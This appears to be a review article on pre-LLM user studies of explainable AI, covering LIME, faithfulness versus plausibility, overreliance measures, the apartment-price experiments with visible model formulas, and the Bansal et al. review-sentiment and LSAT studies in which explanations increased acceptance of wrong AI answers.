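# Misleading explanations of machine learning predictions: user studies before large language models

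## What the explanations were and how their effect on people was measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to show people why a machine learning model gave its output. It grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, when hospitals, lenders and courts were using statistical models that their own staff could not inspect. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, also gave people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions about them, although legal scholars disagreed about how far the claim went. The hope was that doctors and judges who could see the reasons for a prediction would know when to follow it and when to override it.

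In several experiments, people who saw explanations accepted wrong predictions more often than people who did not. In others, participants approved of models they would have rejected had they known how the models worked. The explanations were simple: highlighted words, short lists of rules, and columns of numbers. Most of this work predates chatbots, and later experiments repeated the test with language-model reasoning.

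### What the participants saw

Most of the models in these studies are classifiers. A classifier assigns a case to a category based on a description of the case. For example, it might label a patient as having flu or not from their symptoms, or a hotel review as genuine or fake from its text. It learns to do this from past cases with known answers. Many classifiers are black boxes, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from models whose owners keep them secret. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but Rudin thinks, judging by its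 documentation, that people could understand it well enough if the company published it.

Some explanations show the user the model itself. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an experimenter can display the weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed some participants the weights of a model of apartment prices and hid them from others. A rule list can also be shown in full. The user reads it from the top, and the first rule that fits the case determines the prediction. Rudin gives a rule list for predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On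 data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

When a model is a black box, its explanations have to be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them afterwards. Sometimes the method fits a surrogate model, such as a rule list that imitates the black box across all cases, and the user reads the surrogate instead. More often in the user studies, the method scores how much each input counted towards a single prediction. This is called feature attribution, and users usually see it as highlighted words or coloured patches of an image.

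### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an early and popular attribution method. Suppose a classifier reads a post from an internet discussion group and labels it "atheism" rather than "Christianity". LIME makes several thousand copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs every copy through the classifier. Without looking inside the classifier, it records which words each copy kept and the resulting probability, then fits a small linear model to those records. Copies that keep most of the post count for more in the fit, because the aim is to describe how the classifier behaves near this one post. The user sees the handful of words with the largest weights, coloured by whether they pushed the prediction towards or away from "atheism".

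In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy of the post, and z′ is the list of words still present in it. The factor π(z) gets smaller as the copy becomes less like the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words. For images the procedure is the same, except that LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

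The discussion-group classifier shows why people found this attractive. It scored 94% on posts held back from its training, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran the classifier on ordinary web pages about religion, its accuracy was 57.3%.

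LIME's inventors admitted that no linear model will describe a classifier well if its behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the case in question. They thought the method was fairly robust to variation in the random deletions, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

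Post-hoc explanations that use a surrogate model are usually judged by the surrogate's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a different output in one case out of ten. Rudin notes that users cannot tell which explanations are wrong, so they have reason to doubt all of them.

Even a high-fidelity surrogate, which agrees with the original model on nearly every case, may reach its predictions in a different way. Rudin's example is again the prediction of arrests. Most such models use age and criminal record and don't use race directly, but race is correlated with both in the data. A surrogate could therefore imitate the model quite accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black, but this would be a false account of how the model reached its predictions. Such a surrogate lacks faithfulness,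 which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

A user study can measure whether an explanation helps or harms people's decisions, but it cannot show that the explanation is faithful to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Faithfulness has to be tested separately, which is easiest when the right answer is known in advance. Ribeiro and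 colleagues trained simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the complicated models people need it for.

### Trust and reliance

The experiments often report an effect on "trust", but the word can refer either to how often people followed the model or to how they answered a questionnaire. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares an experiment of each kind. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with a classifier's help, and measured trust by how often they went along with the classifier. Explanations raised trust in this sense. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust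 with a questionnaire, and found that explanations had no effect on it.

Scharowski and colleagues propose using "trust" for the attitude, meaning what a person says or feels about a system's reliability, and "reliance" for the behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts or overrides its advice. Trust questionnaires are a weak guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

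An explanation that exposes a bad model should lower people's trust, so a fall in trust can also count as success. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) observe in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that explanations can help people recognise both correct and wrong outputs, but that researchers have mostly had the correct ones in mind.

Studies of behaviour get around this by checking each decision against the correct answer. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance this way. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, so the results may not apply to doctors or judges.

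### Three comparisons, and a split

An experiment on explanations needs at least three groups of participants, or three rounds with the same participants. In one, people decide without any AI. In another, they see only the AI's answer, and in the third they see the answer with an explanation. Without the no-AI group, researchers can't tell whether the system helped. Leaving out the answer-only group is worse, because any improvement might come entirely from the answer.

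Studies should also report the accuracy of the AI working alone, which is easy to report. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving people's decisions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people alone judged about 51.1% of the reviews correctly, people with the classifier's help about 74.6%, and the classifier alone about 87.0%. The help improved people's accuracy considerably, but the classifier was more accurate without them. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in the other studies they tabulated, none of which showed complementary performance, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, a participant can do well by always agreeing with it, so an explanation that encourages agreement would look like a good one.

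For that reason, the results also need to be split by whether the AI was right. In an invented example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Without an explanation, people accept 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the correct decision.

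| Invented example, 100 cases | AI answer only | AI answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong answers overridden (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 80 |

With the explanation, people accepted 12 wrong answers instead of 8, an increase of half, but they also accepted four more right answers, so their accuracy did not change. If accepting a wrong answer leaves an illness untreated and rejecting a right one leads to a repeat blood test, the first mistake is far more serious, but accuracy counts them equally.

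People in the invented example became more willing to accept whatever the AI told them. If they had instead become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they might have accepted 90% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones, which would have given 86 correct decisions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, measures willingness and discrimination separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice-taking, where one number, d′, measures how well people separate correct advice from incorrect, and another measures their general readiness to accept advice. In the example, d′ falls from about 1.29 to 1.03, which means people also became slightly worse at choosing when to agree.

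The total stays at 80 only because of how often the AI is right. With the same four acceptance rates, correct decisions would rise from 82.5 to 85 if the AI were right in 90 cases, and fall from 75 to 70 if it were right in only 60. The same effect on people can therefore appear as a benefit, no change or harm, depending on which cases the experimenters chose. A change in overall accuracy is hard to interpret unless the results are also split by whether the AI was right.

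But counting accepted errors can mislead too. A participant who always agreed with the AI would also make 80 correct decisions, while accepting all 20 errors. The usual definition counts each of those 20 as overreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that people should not be faulted for accepting advice they had good reason to expect to be correct. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They separate the participants' shortfall into the part caused by siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part caused by siding with it in the wrong cases. When they reanalysed the hotel-review data, participants who saw highlighted words and participants who learned the classifier's accuracy lost about equally through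 their overall rate of agreement, but those who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to side with the AI.

Real experiments have produced results like the invented one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was laid out. But the explanations' effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at judging it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations made people more likely to switch to correct advice than highlighted features did, but also made them less likely to resist wrong advice than participants who saw no explanation. These effects may not generalize. Berger and colleagues examined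 16 explanation conditions from earlier experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice or in how readily they accepted it.

In LIME's best-known test on people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same ten with explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations helped students spot the flaw, but the experiment did not include a good classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a sound model.

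### Two ways of being misled

An explanation can mislead people without being false or intended to deceive. In another of the LIME paper's examples, an image classifier's top answer for a picture of an acoustic guitar is "electric guitar", and LIME highlights the fretboard. That may be a faithful explanation, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that such an explanation raises trust in the classifier even when the top answer is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable. This is fair as a judgment of the classifier, but the explanation also makes the wrong answer easier to believe for somebody who has to decide what is in the picture. A more faithful explanation would not help. Splitting the results by right and wrong advice measures the important outcome, whether people still catch the error.

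People can also build explanations to deceive. In the reverse of Rudin's arrest example, a model that does use race could come with a surrogate that mentions only age, neighbourhood and criminal record. The surrogate could still match the model's outputs closely, and so pass a fidelity check. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of whoever supplies the explanation, and therefore calls pursuing it an ethical issue. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who takes the explanation of a risk score to be the model's real reasoning, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

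Testing this kind of manipulation requires a different experiment. The harm comes from approving the model as a whole, and counting the individual errors people accept can miss it entirely, because a biased model may be right about most of the people it judges unfairly. The experimenter has to know what the model really does, show participants an explanation that hides it, and ask whether they would use the model. One study did this by having law students judge a biased bail model by its explanation. The experimenter should then compare participants' answers with those of people who see a truthful explanation of the same model.

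## Apartment prices: people who could see the model's formula corrected its mistake less

A completely truthful explanation can make a model's mistake harder to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in experiments on apartment prices, where the explanation was the model's complete formula. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all, and preregistered each one by recording their hypotheses beforehand. They posted the results in 2018 and published them in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

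### The formula and the trap

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. For each apartment they saw eight facts: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most participants also saw the prediction of a linear model. The short version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area:

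price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature version kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and picked ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Four groups therefore saw identical predictions, and differed only in whether the model had two or eight features and whether its formula was visible. A fifth group had no model.

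The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. Apartment 12 had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula gives $1,516,000, so participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million. With one bathroom, it would give $816,000. The short formula doesn't include bedrooms, so a participant who noticed the odd layout had information that the formula lacked. Researchers on decision-making call this the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg should overrule it.

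The researchers invented apartment 12 because no real apartment in their data led both versions of the model to make the same large error. It therefore has no true price. Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the short formula gives $1,190,000.

### The first two experiments

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each a flat $2.50. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each one. They then saw another ten apartments, all ordinary, followed by the two trap apartments, numbers 11 and 12. The trap apartments came last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction,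 and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

| Group averages | Short formula visible | Long formula visible | Short formula hidden | Long formula hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance from the model's price | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Distance from the real price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
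| Estimate for apartment 12 (model: $1.5 million) | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million | – |
| Estimate for apartment 12 in Experiment 2 (model: $150,000) | $146,000 | $136,000 | $132,000 | $122,000 | – |

The first three rows cover the ten ordinary apartments in Experiment 1. People who saw the short formula were by far the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow the model's predictions more closely. In the preregistered comparison, the group with the short visible formula and the group with the long hidden one made estimates that were about equally far from the model's price.

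People would have done better by following the model more closely. Its average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000. People with its help did worse than that, but much better than people without it. People who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions than people with the long, hidden one (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they did not act on that confidence. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), in which people forecast demand for bikes, likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between people who could see how the model worked and people who could not.

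Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistake on apartment 12, although the researchers had expected it to help. The model priced the apartment at $1.5 million. With the short formula, people's estimates averaged $1.48 million when they could see the formula and $1.36 million when it was hidden. With the long formula, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. People who could see the formula stayed significantly closer to the model's price (p = 0.003).

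For apartment 11, people who saw a formula were less accurate than people who did not (p < 0.001), as measured by prediction error, the distance |a − u| between a person's estimate u and the real price a. The groups did not differ measurably in deviation, the distance |m − u| between the estimate and the model's price m.

The two measures can disagree because deviation doesn't show whether an estimate is above or below the model's price. Suppose the model's price is $1.2 million and two people estimate $1.1 million and $1.3 million. Both deviate by $100,000, but the apartment sold for $649,000, so the first is wrong by $451,000 and the second by $651,000. A group that goes above the model's price more often can be less accurate without deviating less, which may be what happened here. On this apartment, people who had any model were less accurate than people who had none.

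Experiment 2 tested whether New York's unusually high prices had confused people. The researchers divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the US median, and recruited 750 new participants. The results for apartment 12 were almost the same (last row of the table). Deviation on apartment 11 again showed no clear difference (p = 0.069), and people who could see the formula were again less accurate (p = 0.008). The small difference in stated confidence did not replicate.

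### Estimating before seeing the model

Deviation has another drawback. A person whose estimate ends up near the model's price may have moved a long way towards it or may have been there from the start. For Experiment 3, the researchers therefore turned to weight of advice, a standard measure in psychology that compares a person's estimates before and after the advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

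Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the advice. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. It is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice.

A thousand new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again with their first estimate on the screen, saw the model's prediction and gave a final estimate. In a pilot study, people had seen the model after each apartment, and those with the short visible formula began making first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the weights and were applying them to new apartments, so the researchers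 collected all the first estimates in advance in the main study.

In this experiment, people who could see the model's formula corrected its price as much as everyone else did, both for apartment 11 (p = 0.34) and for apartment 12 (p = 0.85). Making their own estimate first may have led people to look properly at each apartment. But the experiment also dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, cut the practice round from ten apartments to three, and kept people's own first estimate in view. It had no group that saw the model straight away, so it cannot show that estimating first removed the harm from seeing the formula.

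The average weight of advice was 0.64 with either visible formula, 0.55 with the short hidden one and 0.60 with the long hidden one. The main text reports no significant difference, based on the preregistered comparison, which was again between the short visible formula and the long hidden one. In the appendix, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also compare both visible groups with both hidden groups, and in that comparison people gave more weight to a model whose formula they could see (p = 0.001). The same kind of comparison in Experiment 1 had the opposite result, as people strayed slightly further from a model with a visible formula (p = 0.016). Together, these results don't show that a visible formula reliably changes how closely people follow good advice.

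A fifth group saw the long hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert". The group's average weight of advice was 0.61, so the label made no measurable difference.

People who have already committed to an estimate, including experts, still move a long way towards the machine's number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with an AI's figure. In a statistical model of their final answers, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44.

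### Pointing out the odd apartments

Experiment 4 tested whether people with a visible formula had failed to notice the strange layouts. It used only the short formula, and none of its 800 participants had to guess the model's prediction. They saw the 726-square-foot apartment again and a more extreme one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half saw a red message beside these two apartments, warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account.

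| Average estimate | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million), no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million), no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, by $110,000 on each apartment. This time the researchers measured both the size and direction of each deviation from the model's price, so an estimate above that price no longer counted as a correction. The warning lowered estimates in both groups. It closed the gap completely on the larger apartment. On the smaller one, a gap of $50,000 remained, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10) but may still be real. The researchers tested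 the gap separately among people with and without the warning. Their three preregistered hypotheses did not include a direct comparison of the two gaps, which would have been a stronger test of whether the warning removed the harm.

### Overload or acceptance

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload, meaning that people with weights and sums on their screen were less likely to notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. They also suspect anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who saw the short formula had guessed accurately, so they were looking at a number that was too high. People with a hidden formula had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed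 the odd layout would lower the model's prediction. But nobody made such a guess in Experiment 4, and the gap between the groups was nearly as large as before, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

The warning is the best evidence for overload. On the larger apartment, it lowered the average estimate by $160,000 among people who saw the formula but by only $50,000 among people who did not, as one would expect if those who saw the formula had more often missed the layout. The researchers also went back to the first two experiments and found that people with the long visible formula, who had the most to read, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and the least accurate on ordinary apartments. But they lost little accuracy, at most about $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

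Apartment 12 fits the theory less well. The long formula puts many more numbers on the screen than the short one, so it should have made the odd layout harder to notice. But in both experiments, people who saw the long formula ended up further from the model's wrong price than people who saw the short one, which overload can't explain without anchoring.

People may accept a prediction more readily when they understand how it was calculated. Someone who can follow the sum, with three bathrooms at $350,000 each plus the floor area, might feel that $1.5 million is justified. The researchers had considered this possibility before the first experiment, so they registered a hypothesis that allowed for an effect in either direction. If this explanation is right, people should agree most with the formula that is easiest to follow, and on apartment 12 they did. The higher weight of advice in Experiment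 3 also fits. But the explanation does not account for why people who understood the model best followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, or why the visible formula made no difference to apartment 12 in the third.

A field experiment at a large multinational fashion company also counts against a general rule that people accept a model's advice more often when they understand the model. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared a model that staff could interpret with one they could not. MIT Sloan reports that staff accepted advice more often from the model they could not interpret, which was harder to question.

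The warning does not fully separate overload from acceptance, because it both drew people's attention to the layout and gave them a reason to doubt the model. A participant might have noticed the three bathrooms, trusted the sum anyway, and changed their mind only when a red message told them to consider the layout. An experimenter could ask people afterwards whether they had noticed the layout, or show some of them an equally crowded screen of irrelevant figures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not track what people looked at or thought, which they list as a limitation. Inattention explains more of their results than acceptance does, but the idea that the amount of information caused the inattention is still a conjecture.

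### How far the result carries

The participants were laypeople whose pay did not depend on accuracy, so they knew less than an estate agent and had less reason than a buyer to check a suspicious price. The harm also appeared on very few apartments. It was clearest on two invented ones, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and nobody knows exactly what those should cost. Judging by apartment 11, the model's price for apartment 12 seems far too high, but prices of small apartments in the data varied widely, and a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet sold for $1.17 million. Lower estimates for apartment 12 were probably better, but it is impossible to tell by how much.

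Participants also saw the model's actual formula rather than a post-hoc explanation such as LIME's highlighted words. A few highlighted words are quicker to take in than a column of weights, so they might distract people less, but they may also be unfaithful to the model, which the formula could not be. The experiments do not show which difference would matter more. They also do not show that a visible formula is useless for finding mistakes, since the researchers designed the trap apartments by reading the weights and seeing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom.

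## Reviews and law-school questions: explanations raised agreement whether the AI was right or wrong

In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula did the clearest harm in a few odd cases. Bansal and colleagues found signs of a more general problem, in which explanations seemed to make people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Their experiments, published at CHI in 2021, ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition.

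Each participant did one of three tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, and some did the same for Amazon book reviews. Others answered multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). These questions test logical reasoning and require no knowledge of the law. The researchers were more interested in decisions such as medical diagnosis, but thought a large randomized trial of those would be too difficult and ethically fraught.

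### An AI no better than the people

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment shows why equal accuracy matters, since its classifier was far more accurate than the participants. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated that highlighting the influential words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the classifier's answer alone. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. Random highlights carry no information about a review, so much of the benefit probably came from people agreeing with the classifier more often.

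Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by making the AI about as accurate as the participants. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers then chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, with the AI scoring 84% on each set, and 20 LSAT questions on which it scored 65%, so it was wrong about eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, always siding with the AI is on average no better than ignoring it, so people can gain only by choosing when to agree with it.

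Equal accuracy also leaves more room for complementary performance. If the AI is far more accurate than people, they can correct few of its mistakes, because they will usually get those cases wrong too. But people and an equally accurate AI may still make the same mistakes. On the beer reviews, people working alone did worse where the AI was right than where it was wrong, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. On the book reviews, people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same ones.

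The pay scheme discouraged participants from copying the AI. On the reviews, they earned five cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Someone who always agreed with the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The LSAT scheme discouraged copying less, because it paid bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%, and a participant who copied every answer would score 65% and miss only the largest one.

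### Reasons for one answer or for two

For each task, one group worked alone. Every other group saw the AI's recommended answer and its confidence, given as a percentage, and one of these groups saw nothing more. The rest also saw explanations, in one of three forms:

- Top-answer explanations gave reasons only for the answer the AI recommended.
- Top-two explanations also gave reasons for the AI's second choice.
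- Adaptive explanations covered only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and both answers when it was not.

For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a neural network for text, to classify the reviews and used LIME to pick the words that had influenced it most. Some people in a pilot study had found the highlights from a simpler classifier confusing, so one more group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand.

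The adaptive version was meant to discourage blind agreement by showing reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence fell below its median, about 89% on both sets of reviews. People in the adaptive groups therefore saw reasons for both answers on half of the reviews, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. In one case, the AI recommended "positive" for a negative book review with 62.7% confidence, so the highlights marked the most negative sentence as well as the most positive one. A reader who saw only the positive highlight might have missed the reviewer's complaints.

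### No gain over a confidence score

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews they scored 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the AI and 0.82 for people working alone. In relative terms, they scored 2.2% higher than unaided people on book reviews and 20.1% higher on the LSAT. In the studies that Bansal and colleagues had reviewed, people helped by an AI had not outperformed both the AI and unaided people.

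Explanations did not improve on the confidence score. On beer reviews, people who saw reasons for the top answer scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for people who saw the confidence score. That difference was not significant (p = 0.24), nor were the differences on book reviews (p = 0.22) and the LSAT (p = 0.64). Adaptive explanations did no better than the confidence score on any task, and hand-picked highlights did no better than LIME's.

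A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small to detect a benefit, but that is unlikely on the reviews. The reanalysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman gives a range for each effect:

| Change in accuracy compared with confidence only, in percentage points (95% interval) | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to +2) |
| Top two | −2 (−3 to −1) | 0 (−1 to +1) |
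| Adaptive, highlights from LIME | −1 (−2 to 0) | +1 (0 to +2) |
| Adaptive, highlights picked by hand | 0 (−1 to +1) | 0 (−1 to +1) |

Any benefit was therefore at most about two points. Top-two explanations appear to have done slight harm on beer reviews, but Bansal and colleagues did not report a test of that comparison. The LSAT result is probably less precise because each person answered only 20 questions.

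The confidence score was hard to beat because it was very informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right about 24 of the 25 it was more confident about and 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the more confident half of the beer reviews and judged the rest alone, with the usual unaided accuracy of 82%, would get about 89% right overall, which is what the confidence-only group scored. Some participants described using a rule like this. Of the 90 who mentioned the confidence score when asked how they had used the AI, 27% said they distrusted the AI below a certain score, usually somewhere above 80%.

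*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore does not count these experiments as successes for explanations, although people and the AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld had both worked on the experiments. Meta-analyses of later studies have also found little benefit from explanations on average.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's top answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. The AI made 42 right recommendations and eight wrong ones, so a gain of one percentage point on the right ones offsets a loss of about five points on the wrong ones.

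On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's top answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. There were only eight wrong recommendations, so this is less than half a review per person.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations increased people's blind trust in the AI, a stronger claim than their statistics support. Every significance test they report compares overall accuracy. They give averages with 95% intervals for right and wrong recommendations separately, but no tests. The most useful test would have compared the effect of explanations when the AI was right with their effect when it was wrong. They also report no test for the 5% gain on book reviews.

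The small number of AI mistakes is a more serious limitation. Everyone working on a task saw the same items, so the results for wrong recommendations depend on eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. Recruiting more participants would not have fixed this. Other beer reviews, perhaps with less persuasive sentences to highlight, might have given a different result.

For the LSAT questions, lower accuracy when the AI was wrong is only indirect evidence that people agreed with it more often. Each question has four options, so someone can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. A review has only two possible labels, so lower accuracy on wrong recommendations means that people accepted more of them.

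Still, the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. It appeared in the pilot with the simpler classifier, in which 150 people judged beer reviews. It appeared again in the main study, on beer reviews and on the LSAT, where the explanations were completely different. The experiments are fairly good evidence that explanations can make people accept more wrong answers, but the book reviews suggest that they do not always do so.

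The researchers explain the book-review result by suggesting that most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes. The screen showed participants their accuracy as they went along, so they may have started ignoring the AI after a few obvious errors. One participant reported giving up on the AI's advice after following it to two wrong answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people on book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. The explanation is plausible, but people and the AI tended to find the same book reviews hard, which should have made the AI's mistakes less obvious.

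When the AI was unsure, adaptive explanations gave reasons for both answers, and people who saw them agreed with the AI less often than people who saw reasons for only one answer. But this did not make them significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer, and adaptive explanations gave no warning when the AI was confident but wrong.

Bansal and colleagues had hoped that the highlights would reveal the AI's mistakes by looking odd when it was wrong. But when they looked through the examples informally, they found that the highlights usually seemed plausible even then. A faithful explanation can make a wrong answer look reasonable, as with the guitar that LIME explained by its fretboard. A negative review often contains some praise, and LIME may correctly highlight that praise as the reason the classifier labeled the review positive.

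### Written arguments for right and wrong answers

Highlighted words can't show that one statement contradicts another, so the LSAT groups read short written arguments instead. One of the researchers condensed the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences each. The book gave no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researchers wrote a logical case for each one, matching the tone and approximate length of the condensed explanations.

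Participants who saw explanations could therefore read a fluent argument for whichever answer the AI chose. The arguments for its 13 correct answers came from a professional study guide, while those for its seven wrong answers came from someone who knew the answers were wrong and was trying to make them sound right. None of the arguments was faithful, because none described how RoBERTa had chosen its answer.

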